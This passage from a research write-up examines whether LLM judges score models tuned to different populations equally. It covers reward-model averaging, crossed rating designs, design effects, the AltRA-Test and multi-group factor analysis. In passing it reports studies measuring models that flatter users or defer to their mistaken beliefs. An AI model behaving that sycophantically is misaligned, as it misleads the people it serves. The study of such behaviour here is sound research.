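The judges' consensus was also more informative in some languages than in others. The correlation between two judges exceeded the correlation between a judge and a person by 0.227 in Bengali but by only 0.005 in Telugu. Some of this spread is probably noise, since the number of answers per language ranged from 60 to 300. A small gap can also occur when judges agree poorly with both people and each other. Still, an evaluator who found that consensus was a fair guide to human agreement in Telugu would have no reason to assume the same in Bengali.

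The second dataset contained medical advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. When judges chose the better of two answers, they agreed more with one another (kappa 0.445) than with people (kappa 0.128). This result is harder to interpret because the dataset combined the ratings of 15 annotators without recording who gave which, so nobody can calculate how well the annotators agreed among themselves. The researchers' examples of disagreement concern access to healthcare, affordability, overmedicalisation and emotional framing, where a population's circumstances and values could reasonably change what counts as good advice.

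On the medical data, three open models disagreed with people mostly about which answers deserved high scores, and less because the models avoided the ends of the scale. Before training, they used only about a third of the human spread of scores. Fine-tuning on human ratings, followed by preference training, widened their spread to slightly more than the human one, but their average correlation with people rose only from 0.081 to 0.132. Someone who stretches a judge's scores to match a community's range could easily miss this remaining disagreement.

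### Where a judge's standard might come from

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that judges share a standard because developers train them on overlapping texts with similar methods. One of those methods uses a reward model, a scorer that learns from people's choices between responses and then guides the tuning of another model. In their review of earlier work, Ali and colleagues note that most such training relies on the assumption that a single reward model can represent everyone's preferences. The result is an implicit average that prioritizes majority preferences.

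For example, suppose 70% of the comparisons come from people in group A, who always prefer a formal reply, and 30% come from people in group B, who always prefer a casual one. Reward models usually treat the probability that raters choose one reply as a logistic function of the difference in reward. The best fit then gives formal replies an advantage of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in every conversation. The model cannot represent B's different preference, so if it were used as a judge, it would give lower scores to casual outputs written for B, even though B's members prefer them.

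Tuning can make the imbalance worse, because a model that maximises this reward will reply formally every time rather than 70% of the time. Ali and colleagues cite work on an extreme form of this called preference collapse, in which training disregards minority preferences altogether. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) also cites evidence that optimising against a single reward model makes outputs more uniform. This research explains how a scorer could come to favour the larger group of raters, but it does not establish which population's values current reward models favour, or by how much.

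Developers also train models to have particular characters, meaning stable dispositions and values. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories and found that the judge's character shifted its scores. Judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or model family. They were no better at recognising the character of the model that wrote a story when that model came from their own family.

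A judge's character makes the comparison between A's and B's models unfair when it shifts one model's scores more than the other's, but not when it shifts both equally. Garg found one such unequal effect, a judge's small preference for its own character. Mukherjee and colleagues looked for favouritism in their medical data and found that judges rated answers from their own model family no differently than other judges did.

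These results suggest that self-preference is a minor problem. They don't rule out the main problem, which is that a judge whose character is unlike that of either tuned model may still recognize A's way of showing respect better than B's.

In *EigenBench* (2025), models judge one another's alignment with a chosen constitution, a written statement of values, and the models that score best receive more weight as judges. This assumes that a model whose behaviour fits the constitution better is also a better judge of whether others' behaviour fits it. Garg's finding partly supports this assumption because it implies that the choice of judge makes a difference, but it does not show that the better-behaved model is the more accurate judge. The weights also come from the models' own judgements, so an error that all of them share could remain after weighting, much as it remains after averaging in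 a panel.

### Models tuned on different groups' ratings

The experiment by Ali and colleagues, introduced at the start, is the closest of these studies to the case of A and B. They repeated the tuning on seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, training each to favour the responses a group had rated higher. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response showed emotional awareness, yes or no. Averaged over the seven models, it recognised emotional awareness in about five more responses per hundred from the liberal-tuned and White-tuned versions than from their counterparts. Tuning on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

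The experts checked the judge on only 50 responses, too few to give useful agreement rates for each group, and the study included no separate rates. It compared 17 kinds of tuning, so an even spread would have given about three responses from each. Even with 25 responses from liberal-tuned models and 25 from conservative-tuned ones, each agreement rate would have had a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The difference between the two rates would have had a standard error of about 10 points, twice the size of the effect measured with the judge.

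Ali and colleagues attribute the differences between models to real differences in how the groups evaluate harm and emotional quality. The liberal-tuned and White-tuned models scored higher on emotional awareness but showed no significant difference in toxicity, which modestly supports this explanation. If GPT-4o-mini generally favoured these models' writing style, we would expect it to give them better scores on both qualities. However, a judge can favour a style on only one criterion, and a non-significant difference does not prove that there is no difference.

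Women agreed with each other about toxicity as much as men did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 for both groups, where 1 is perfect agreement), so noisier ratings probably do not explain why the models trained on men's feedback scored worse.

The judge may also be biased. Alipour and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's ratings of offensive language correlated more closely with White raters' than with Black raters' in all five of their datasets. If its ratings of emotional awareness lean the same way, it would tend to give higher scores to models tuned on White raters' preferences, which would match the direction of the difference Ali and colleagues found. The prompt may also affect the scores. It instructed GPT-4o mini to act as a fairness and safety researcher when scoring toxicity, and described toxic language as including attacks "especially toward cultural, racial, or gender groups". People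 who worry more about profanity, for example, than about such attacks might define toxicity differently.

Tuning may also change more than the quality raters were asked about. *Subliminal preference transfer in LLMs*, a study from Stanford, tests whether models trained on the preferences of people from different countries differ in style even on prompts unrelated to politics. If they do, a judge's scores for respect or emotional awareness could instead reflect the style of a group's models.

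None of the studies described here ran a full invariance test on a judge scoring models tuned to different populations, so their evidence on invariance is indirect. Most also lack the data for such a test, because multi-group factor analysis needs several item scores for the same quality. Ali and colleagues had one score per quality, and Ochieng and colleagues had one overall score per story. Mukherjee and colleagues had several criteria, but the models they studied were not tuned to the populations whose members rated the answers.

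## Designing the study: groups, rubric, outputs and reference ratings

To test directly whether a judge scores A's and B's models equivalently, a study needs outputs from models tuned for each population, several item scores per output, and ratings of the same outputs by people from both populations. If any of these is missing, analysts can rarely make up for it afterwards. The first decision is who A and B are, because the rubric, prompts, models and raters all depend on it.

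### Choosing the populations

A researcher can define populations by demographics, such as country or religion, or by values measured with a questionnaire. Demographics are easier to record. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses them as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly.

Two demographic groups may hold much the same values. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged each scenario. The participants were mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, and their inclination to favour actions showing a given trait was consistent across demographic groups. The values of people in different countries can also overlap heavily. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, and in every country people differed widely in whether they preferred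 traditional or secular responses. If groups A and B overlap this much, a judge may pass an invariance test because the two sets of outputs hardly differ.

Measured values are a more direct basis for forming groups, but general questionnaires may not predict ratings well. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness and answered questions about their life values, moral foundations and empathy. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between traits. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation came from the prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain.

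Questions close to the topic, such as whether adults should follow their parents' wishes, will probably separate raters better. But the researcher shouldn't group raters by how they score the outputs, because that would guarantee that the groups disagree. If a developer plans to release one model per country, the researcher should group raters by country and record their values as additional information.

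### The quality and its rubric

An invented example shows what the remaining decisions involve. The quality is "respectful guidance", meaning how respectfully a model helps somebody with a personal decision. Population A stresses individual choice and population B stresses family duty. The judge scores each output from 1 to 5 on six items:

1. answers the question
2. facts correct
3. acknowledges the situation
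4. warns of real risks
5. supports the user's own choice
6. avoids moral instruction

Suppose a user asks whether to take a job abroad while a parent is ill. A model tuned for A might set out the options and leave the decision to the user. A model tuned for B might describe what the family would lose and suggest talking to the parent first. People in B could find the second reply more respectful, but it would score poorly on items 5 and 6. Experts from A could easily write those two items without noticing that they describe A's idea of respect. Items 1 to 4 look safer, although item 4 would cause the same problem if the populations disagreed about whether a family rift is a "real risk".

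A rubric needs at least four items per quality to test whether a model with one latent variable fits. With n items, the data provide n(n + 1)/2 variances and covariances. If the analyst fixes the variance of the latent variable at 1, the model has 2n unknowns, a loading and a noise variance for each item. Three items provide six numbers for six unknowns, so the model generally fits perfectly whether or not it is true. Four items provide ten numbers for eight unknowns, and six provide 21 for 12. Extra items also help when some are biased, because if items 5 and 6 favour A, the other four are still available for comparison.

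The items should all describe one quality. Ali and colleagues collected ratings on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, but these can't serve as five items for one latent variable. Of the responses that participants rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8% as toxic.

### Prompts and tuned models

Prompts have to allow replies that reflect different values. One example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* is "I'm struggling with a loss", to which some users would want a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one. Replies to a question about the boiling point of water would not help the researcher measure respect.

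People from both populations can choose the prompts before anybody scores an output. In an invariance study, picking the prompts on which the judge sees the largest difference between models would over-represent prompts on which the judge exaggerates that difference. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) chose 36 prompts this way for a human evaluation, which suited its purpose of making value differences visible to people. Every model should answer the same prompts, so that a difference in topics can't be mistaken for a difference in quality.

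In the example, each population has 20 tuned models, and each model answers the same 20 prompts. That gives 400 outputs per population and 800 in total.

Researchers can tune a model to a group by describing the group in the prompt or by training on its members' answers. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) covers both approaches for 13 groups in a US opinion survey. Agarwal and colleagues turned answers to an international values survey into about 500,000 synthetic preferences and trained a separate model for each of five countries. Training brought the models 15.7% to 27.7% closer to their target country's cultural profile, compared with 1.4% to 6.3% for naming the country in the prompt.

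Even so, the trained models kept only about 18% of the variation between the real countries' profiles. This figure may be too low, because it rests on scores from an LLM judge, GPT-5 Mini, and a judge insensitive to cultural differences would make the models look more alike than they are. In a separate check, human evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan chose which response was more typical of their country's values. They preferred the trained model to the untrained one with a probability of 0.66. In Brazil the figure was 0.58, which was not significantly better than chance. A researcher should run a check like this before the main study, since the test will be of little use if people in B can't recognise the models tuned for them.

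Each population needs several models because training is partly random. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment with pairs of identical models, one trained mostly on feedback from Democrats and the other mostly on feedback from Republicans. After strong training, the two gave different answers to 40.9% of new questions on which the parties disagree, compared with about 3% to 4% after weaker training. But the experiment had no pairs trained separately on the same mix of feedback, so its results don't show how often two "Democratic" models would have differed from each other. Similarly, a researcher with only one model per population can't tell an effect of B's values from random variation in the training of B's model.

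The two sets of models should otherwise match in base model, training method and amount of feedback. Ali and colleagues gave each group's models an equal number of ratings for this reason. Matching won't make the models equal in quality, though, because tuning a model to a group's opinions can also change how sycophantic it is. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* sets out to measure this side effect. If B's models flatter users more, a lower score for respectful guidance could be correct.

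### The crossed design

The judge and both groups of raters have to score the same outputs so that a correct lower score can be distinguished from a biased one. Each letter in this table stands for an average score.

| Scored by | Outputs of A-tuned models | Outputs of B-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Raters from A | a₁ | a₂ |
| Raters from B | b₁ | b₂ |
| LLM judge | j₁ | j₂ |

Differences between cells are more informative than any single cell's average, because a low average may come from poor outputs or a strict rater.

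| Contrast | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| a₁ − a₂ | How much better A's models are by A's standard |
| b₁ − b₂ | How much better A's models are by B's standard |
| j₁ − j₂ | How much better A's models are according to the judge |
| (j₁ − j₂) − (a₁ − a₂) | The judge's bias towards A's models, by A's standard |
| (j₁ − j₂) − (b₁ − b₂) | The judge's bias towards A's models, by B's standard |
| (a₁ − a₂) − (b₁ − b₂) | How far the populations disagree about the two sets of models |

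If B's raters are one point stricter about everything, b₁ and b₂ both fall by one and the contrasts don't change. This holds only if the same people score both sets of outputs.

The last contrast equals the fifth minus the fourth, and it limits how closely any judge can match both populations. Suppose A's raters put A's models 0.5 points ahead and B's raters put B's models 0.3 points ahead. The populations then disagree by 0.8 points, so any gap the judge reports will be at least 0.4 points away from one population's ratings. If the populations agree about the gap and the judge reports a different one, the error comes from the judge.

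Raters should see the outputs in random order, without knowing which population each model was tuned for. They should also give their own opinion, because a rater from B who guesses what others in B think may repeat a stereotype, as LLM judges do when they answer as a member of a group. Agarwal and colleagues instead asked evaluators what was typical of their country, because their sample was mostly young and male and could not represent the country's views.

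In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) present a test of whether an LLM can replace one member of a panel of human raters without reducing agreement too much. In simulations where a larger and a smaller group held different standards, an LLM that followed the larger group usually passed. They suggest running the test separately within groups when a judge should represent each group, which takes at least three ratings per output from each group. Three raters from each population for all 800 outputs would mean 4,800 reviews of six items each. To reduce that number, people could rate a random sample while the judge scores all the outputs.

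### A small real example

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* uses part of this design, with GPT and Claude models in place of A's and B's. Participants used one of six models, three from each family, to produce an image, a job-application message and some humorous acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5 on four criteria per task. Three people who did not know which model had helped scored 54 submissions per task on the same criteria.

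| Scored by | Work made with GPT models | Work made with Claude models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.52 | 3.40 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 3.85 | 3.56 | 0.29 |

The judge scored GPT-based work 0.29 points higher and the human raters scored it 0.12 points higher, so less than half of the judge's gap appeared in the human ratings. The difference between the gaps is the 0.18 points mentioned earlier, not 0.17, because the averages in the table are rounded. Its p-value of 0.07 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.02 to 0.38, so the judge may have scored the families by the same standard, or bias may account for most of its gap.

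The judge's scores correlated with the human average at 0.483 for Claude-based work and 0.179 for GPT-based work. With 27 participants per model family, a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p is about 0.2 by a standard approximation).

This hardly matters for the study's own conclusions, because they concern stronger and weaker models within each family, and adjusting for family left the results practically unchanged. It would matter to a developer who wanted to know which family was better.

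The example also lacks several parts of the full design. All the raters came from the researchers' own lab, so there is only one human row. Three models per family are too few to separate a family's tendencies from those of one model. DALL-E 3 generated the images for both families, so in one of the three tasks the models influenced the result only through their prompts.

### How much 400 outputs are worth

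A model that lectures users about one decision will probably lecture them about others. Its 20 outputs therefore tell the researcher less than 20 outputs from 20 different models would. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this as the share of the variation in scores that lies between models. If each model supplies m outputs, the variance of a group's average is larger than it would be with independent outputs by a factor called the design effect:

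design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In the example ρ is 0.2, so the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. Each population's 400 outputs therefore give as much information about its average as about 83 independent outputs would (400/4.8).

Ignoring the dependence between outputs can produce false findings. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the judge's averages for A and B differ by 0.2 points. An analyst who treated all outputs as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.07 for the difference and call the difference highly significant. The correct standard error is about 0.15, so a difference of 0.2 could easily arise by chance.

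More prompts do little to help, while more models help a lot.

| Outputs per population | Design effect | Equivalent independent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 models × 20 prompts | 4.8 | 83 |
| 20 models × 40 prompts | 8.8 | 91 |
| 40 models × 20 prompts | 4.8 | 167 |
| 1 model × 400 prompts | 80.8 | 5 |

With 20 models, the total cannot exceed 20/0.2 = 100, however many prompts are used. The last row describes a developer who compares one model for A with one for B. That developer's position is worse than the row shows, because ρ can't be estimated from a single model.

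The same calculation applies to the sample that people rate. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough for their test. A hundred outputs from one population are equivalent to about 56 independent outputs if five come from each of the 20 models, but to only 21 if they consist of all 20 outputs from each of five models.

Outputs that answer the same prompt also resemble each other, as do scores from the same rater. Part of this similarity cancels out when every model answers the same prompts and every rater scores both sets. Statistical models can account for the rest. For example, Agarwal and colleagues used a mixed-effects regression, which estimates separate effects for each evaluator and each question.

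### Existing datasets

Several public datasets record who gave each rating. Aroyo and colleagues collected two sets of safety ratings for conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Every rater rated every conversation in the smaller set, which makes it useful for comparing agreement between groups. The larger set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the United States and India. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links people's scores for model responses to their detailed profiles and their stated preferences about how models should behave. For *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), local raters and an automated evaluator assessed the same responses for safety and cultural appropriateness.

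| Source | What people rated | Raters | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aroyo and colleagues, smaller set | 350 conversations, on 16 safety criteria | 104 people in the US | Models tuned to different groups, since one chatbot produced every conversation |
| *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* | 68,371 responses | 1,500 people from many countries | Several raters per prompt |
| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* | 233,319 comparisons between responses | 3,603 people in five countries | Scores on separate items |
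| Li and colleagues | 150 prompts | 100 people with measured values | Ratings of responses |
| Ali and colleagues | 1,761 responses, on five qualities | 1,095 people in the US and Germany | Several items per quality, and responses from tuned models |
| *Pluralis v0.1* | Responses to prompts with images | Small local groups, such as four people for Indian English | Enough raters to represent a population |

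The comparisons from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* could help tune models to each population. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people chose between the same responses, and the researchers had a model write responses that deliberately differed in values. But none of the datasets includes both populations' ratings of outputs from models tuned to each population.

Ali and colleagues' data could still support a cheap pilot. One untuned model wrote all the responses under five instructions, including to answer as a Republican voter and to focus on promoting equality. A researcher could compare liberals' and conservatives' average ratings for each instruction, have a judge score the same responses and fill all six cells of the crossed table. Each response has only about three raters, too few to compare the groups on individual responses. Because one model wrote everything,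 the pilot could show how the judge's scores vary with the instructions, but not whether its bias would hold across many models tuned for A and B.

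## Checking agreement separately within each population

Once people from both populations have rated the outputs, a researcher can calculate how well the judge agrees with each population. This isn't possible in most validation studies, because the annotators all come from one small group or because nobody recorded which population each annotator belonged to.

### Who checks the judges

Three validations from 2026 show how much the annotators vary. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models for social behaviour that could harm users, such as flattering them or deferring to their mistaken beliefs. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each response broke a given rule. Six annotators checked 90 of its verdicts, with two annotators per response. The kappa between judge and annotators was 0.71, close to the 0.76 between annotators. In a second check of 180 responses, the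 judge agreed least with the annotators on deference and flattery, matching them 70% of the time. On flattery, the annotators matched each other 90% of the time.

The annotators were members of the researchers' own group, and Huang and colleagues warn that these annotators' labels may not transfer to other languages, cultures or groups of users. Even within the group, the judge's kappa differed between two annotators who labelled the same 30 responses, at 0.77 with one and 0.43 with the other. Four responses account for the gap, so it may be chance, but a study with a single annotator would have reported only one of these figures.

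*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) used a single annotator, who was also an author. Models had to predict or decide what would happen to two equally qualified candidates, and the judge recorded which candidate, if either, got the better outcome. The judge's kappa with the annotator was 0.978 over 720 responses. The annotator could not see the judge's labels but knew the study's hypotheses, which the researchers acknowledge could have introduced bias. The high kappa is still believable, because people with very different values would usually agree on which candidate a response had favoured, though they might disagree on whether a response was respectful.

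In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) recruited 151 people online to rate 300 responses, which a panel of three LLM judges also scored. The intraclass correlation between people and judges ranged from 0.12 for deference to 0.51 for guardedness (how cautious a model is and how readily it refuses). The raters lived in six English-speaking countries and spoke English as their main language. Contreras collected no other personal data, so nobody can check whether the judges agreed better with, say, secular raters than with religious ones.

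### Using people as the benchmark

A judge's agreement with people is easier to interpret alongside people's agreement with each other. A correlation of 0.12 looks poor, but Contreras's raters hardly agreed with each other about deference either (0.20). *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduced a statistical test for this comparison, the Alt-Test. It sets aside one annotator at a time and checks whether the judge matches the remaining annotators at least as well as that person does, within a margin. The judge passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the annotators.

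This test can go wrong when the annotators come from two populations. Suppose four come from A and two from B, and the judge scores as people in A do. When the test sets aside an annotator from B, four of the remaining five are from A, so the judge agrees with the remaining five better than the annotator from B does. The judge therefore outperforms annotators from B more easily than those from A, even though it doesn't apply B's standard.

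The Alt-Test also needs the same annotators to label every output, which is rarely practical in a large study. The AltRA-Test, which Omar and colleagues published in November 2026, removes this requirement. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of outputs with replacement, as large as the original set.
2. Draw three human labels for each sampled output.
3. Make a second panel by replacing one of the three labels, chosen at random, with the judge's.
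4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panels (αₕ) and for the mixed panels (αₘ). Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.
5. Calculate the loss of agreement to allow, which is 10% of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − αₕ).
6. Repeat these steps several hundred times. The judge passes if αₘ plus the allowed loss exceeds αₕ in at least 95% of the repetitions.

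If people agree at 0.60, for example, the allowed loss is 0.04, and the mixed panels have to stay reliably above 0.56.

The test seems to work well when there is a right answer. On a set of photographs with known labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Across 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt and in 95 when Omar and colleagues counted the best of several prompts for each judge.

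A pass means much less when people disagree a lot. Two of the three pairs in a mixed panel include the judge. If the judge uses each score about as often as people do, then

αₘ = ⅓αₕ + ⅔αⱼ

where αⱼ is the judge's agreement with a single person. With enough outputs, the judge therefore passes whenever

αⱼ > αₕ − 0.15 × (1 − αₕ)

To pass the test, the judge needs to agree with people at 0.54 when they agree with each other at 0.60, but only at 0.08 when they agree at 0.20. In simulations, judges that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where people agree at 0.2 or more.

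### Testing each group of raters

The AltRA-Test draws its three labels from all the annotators together, so most of them usually come from the larger population. With eight annotators from A and two from B, 93% of possible panels of three have at least two people from A. Omar and colleagues simulated pools of ten annotators divided into two groups, with splits ranging from nine and one to five and five. Each group had its own correct answers. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, and could do so even when its labels were somewhat noisier than people's. When the split was very uneven, a judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if it made fewer mistakes by that group's standard than the group's own members did.

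Omar and colleagues therefore also ran the test separately within 13 groups of raters, defined by age, education, gender and race. They used DICES-350, the smaller of the two sets of chatbot safety ratings that Aroyo and colleagues collected. When the panels came from all raters, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra passed, as did Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro and Gemma-3-12B. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13 groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6-Luna also failed in two other groups.

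The test's threshold depends on how much the members of each group agree with each other, so the test can't show that these three judges understand Latinx raters' views of safety less well than other people's. The last column below gives the result of applying the formula above to the human agreement that Omar and colleagues report.

| Raters | Agreement among the raters | Agreement the judge needs with one rater |
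|---|---|---|
| All | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Latinx | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Black | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| White | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Latinx raters agreed with each other more than any other group did, so their test was the hardest for a judge to pass. White raters agreed with each other least, and with enough data a judge could pass their test even if its labels were almost unrelated to theirs. A judge could therefore agree equally well with both groups but pass only the White raters' test.

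The threshold may not be the whole explanation, since Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra passed among Black raters, where the threshold was nearly as high. But all the failures were narrow, and a narrow failure in one group alongside a pass in another is weak evidence that the judge agrees less with the first group. Human agreement was also below the recommended 0.2 in eight of the 13 groups, so many of the passes mean little too. The result does show that a judge can pass with pooled raters without passing in every group. To test whether a judge agrees better with one group than another, a researcher should estimate the difference directly and give its confidence interval.

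Requiring a pass in every group also makes it easier to reject a good judge. In the simulations, judges that were more accurate than people passed 88% of the time with 100 outputs and 98% of the time with 200. If results in different groups were independent, the chance of passing in all of them would be:

| Groups in which the judge must pass | 100 outputs | 200 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 98% |
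| 2 | 77% | 96% |
| 13 | 19% | 77% |

The real chance of passing in all 13 groups would be higher than this, because the groups share members and rate the same conversations. Still, requiring a pass in every group lowers the overall chance of passing much less with two populations, such as A and B, than with 13 groups.

The AltRA-Test resamples outputs as if they were independent, but in the example study, each tuned model supplies 20 outputs that resemble each other. The study therefore needs to resample whole models, with all their outputs, so that the results don't look more certain than they are.

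Besides splitting the raters, a researcher should split the outputs by the population their model was tuned for. DICES-350 doesn't allow this, since one chatbot produced all its conversations. With both splits, the example study would have four tests: A's raters on A's outputs, A's raters on B's outputs, and the same two for B's raters.

### Why high agreement is not enough

Even a judge that passes all four tests may compare the two sets of models unfairly. Suppose experts from A score all 800 outputs, and their scores have the same average in both sets and a standard deviation of 0.8 in each. Suppose also that the judge matches the experts' scores, except that it scores each output from a B-tuned model 0.2 points lower.

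Among A's outputs, the correlation between judge and experts is 1. It is also 1 among B's outputs, because subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation. Over all outputs together, the deduction adds a little variation to the judge's scores that the experts' scores don't have. With σ for the standard deviation of the expert scores and δ for the deduction, and with equal numbers of outputs in each set, the correlation is

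r = σ / √(σ² + δ²/4) = 0.8 / √(0.64 + 0.01) = 0.99

The experts rate the two sets of models equally, but the judge rates A's models 0.2 points higher, even though it is outstanding by the usual standards.

Larger deductions are also hard to detect from the correlation. The last column of this table gives the share of pairs (one output from each set) in which the judge prefers A's output but the experts prefer B's, assuming normally distributed scores.

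| Points taken off B's outputs | Correlation within each set | Correlation over all outputs | Pairs reversed in A's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 17% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 31% |

Developers usually compare models rather than single outputs, which makes the deduction more harmful. Averaging a model's scores over 20 prompts removes much of the random variation but does not reduce the deduction. If a fifth of the variation in expert scores lies between models, as assumed for the study design, model averages have a standard deviation of about 0.39. A deduction of 0.2 then reverses about 14% of comparisons between an A-tuned and a B-tuned model, twice the share for single outputs. The judge's and the experts' model averages still correlate at 0.97.

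Researchers commonly validate judges on model averages. In Contreras's study, the correlation between judges and people on guardedness rose from 0.60 for single responses to 0.78 for model averages. Such a rise isn't evidence that a judge treats two populations' models alike.

Unlike a correlation, Krippendorff's alpha falls when one rater scores consistently lower than another. But the AltRA-Test compares the judge with individual people, whose scores are noisy, so a judge with little noise can pass despite a large bias. Suppose people agree at 0.60 on B's outputs, and the judge gives exactly the score that they share, minus 0.2 points. With alpha calculated from squared differences, replacing one person with this judge raises agreement from 0.60 to 0.68. With enough outputs, the judge would still pass with a deduction of up to about 0.7 points, even though the test used only B's outputs.

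Omar and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which a judge fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin. That version would reject this judge, but it would also reject an unbiased judge with equally little noise, so it can't identify a bias against one population's models. It is meant for studies that need to preserve the variation among people.

The direct check is to calculate the judge's bias towards A's models from the crossed design, by subtracting the raters' gap between the two sets from the judge's gap. In the example, the bias is 0.2 points by the standard of A's experts, however high the correlation is. The calculation uses the same ratings as the agreement tests but may need more of them. If the judge is as noisy as one person in the last example and three people rate each output, 100 outputs from each set give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.21 points,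 which is too wide to detect a deduction of 0.2. Using all 400 outputs from each set would narrow the interval to about ±0.10, though it would be somewhat wider if the judge's errors are similar for outputs from the same model.

An average difference doesn't show which rubric items the judge gets wrong. A deduction of 0.2 could be spread over all six items or come from one or two that describe A's idea of respect, so the next test uses the item scores.

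## Testing the rubric with multi-group factor analysis

A researcher can use multi-group factor analysis to find out whether particular items favour A's models. The researcher fits the same statistical model to the judge's item scores for both sets of outputs, at first letting the model's parameters differ between A and B. The researcher then makes more and more of the parameters equal, checking each time whether the model still fits. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) describes this method as the most popular way to examine invariance.

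### The model

For each rubric item, the model is the equation introduced at the start:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the judge's score on item i, αᵢ is the intercept, λᵢ is the loading, and the quality ξ is how respectful the output's guidance is. The error εᵢ includes random variation in the judge's answers and any feature of the output that affects only this item's score. A and B can each have their own intercepts, loadings and error variances.

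Since nobody observes ξ, the analyst has to estimate these parameters from the averages, variances and covariances of the item scores. If quality has mean κ and variance ψ in a group, and the errors on item i have variance θᵢ, the model predicts that

- the mean of Xᵢ is αᵢ + λᵢκ
- the variance of Xᵢ is λᵢ²ψ + θᵢ
- the covariance of Xᵢ and Xₖ is λᵢλₖψ

We can estimate the loadings from the covariances because the model assumes that two items vary together only to the extent that both depend on quality. An LLM judge may break this assumption if its overall impression of an output affects every item score (the halo effect, discussed later).

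In the example, every item has a loading of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.96, and quality has a variance of 1 in both groups. Each item score therefore has a variance of 1.6, and any two items correlate at 0.4. All intercepts are 3.5, except for B on items 5 (supports the user's own choice) and 6 (avoids moral instruction), where they are 2.9. On these two items, the judge scores B's outputs 0.6 points lower than equally respectful outputs from A's models.

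Quality has no natural unit or zero point. Doubling every value of ξ and halving every loading would leave the model's predictions unchanged. The analyst must choose a scale, usually by setting the mean of A's quality to 0 and its variance to 1. Cheung (2025), in *Measurement Invariance*, instead uses a reference item with a loading of 1 and an intercept of 0, so that one unit of quality equals one point on that item. Either way, the analyst can estimate B's mean and variance on the same scale only by assuming that some parameters are equal in the two groups.

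### From configural to scalar invariance

The test compares three models.

| Model | What is equal for A and B | Degrees of freedom in the example | What a good fit permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure the quality | 18 | No comparison between the groups yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | 23 | Comparing how quality relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | 28 | Comparing average quality |

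The degrees of freedom are the number of averages, variances and covariances minus the number of parameters the model estimates. Six items provide 21 variances and covariances for 12 parameters, which leaves 9 degrees of freedom per group. Making the loadings equal removes six parameters but lets the analyst estimate the variance of the quality in B, so it adds five degrees of freedom. Making the intercepts equal also adds five, because it removes six parameters but lets the analyst estimate the mean of the quality in B.

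For configural invariance, Leitgöb and colleagues recommend checking that the model fits in every group and that the standardised loadings are acceptable, for example above 0.3 or 0.4. The loadings in the example are 0.63. A loading near zero for B would suggest that the item doesn't measure respect in B's outputs.

Metric invariance lets a researcher compare changes in quality between A and B. Suppose the judge responds only half as strongly to respect on items 5 and 6 when it scores B's outputs, so those items have loadings of 0.4 instead of 0.8. If a developer improves both sets of models by one unit of quality, the average score rises by 0.80 points for A's models but only (4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.4)/6 = 0.67 points for B's. The developer might wrongly conclude that the new training works less well for B.

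Unequal loadings also mean that the size of the bias depends on quality. If all intercepts are 3.5, the expected average scores are:

| Quality of the output | From A's models | From B's models |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.70 | 2.83 |
| 0 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| +1 | 4.30 | 4.17 |

The judge would overrate B's worst outputs and underrate its best ones. The group averages could still be the same, so comparing them might not reveal these errors.

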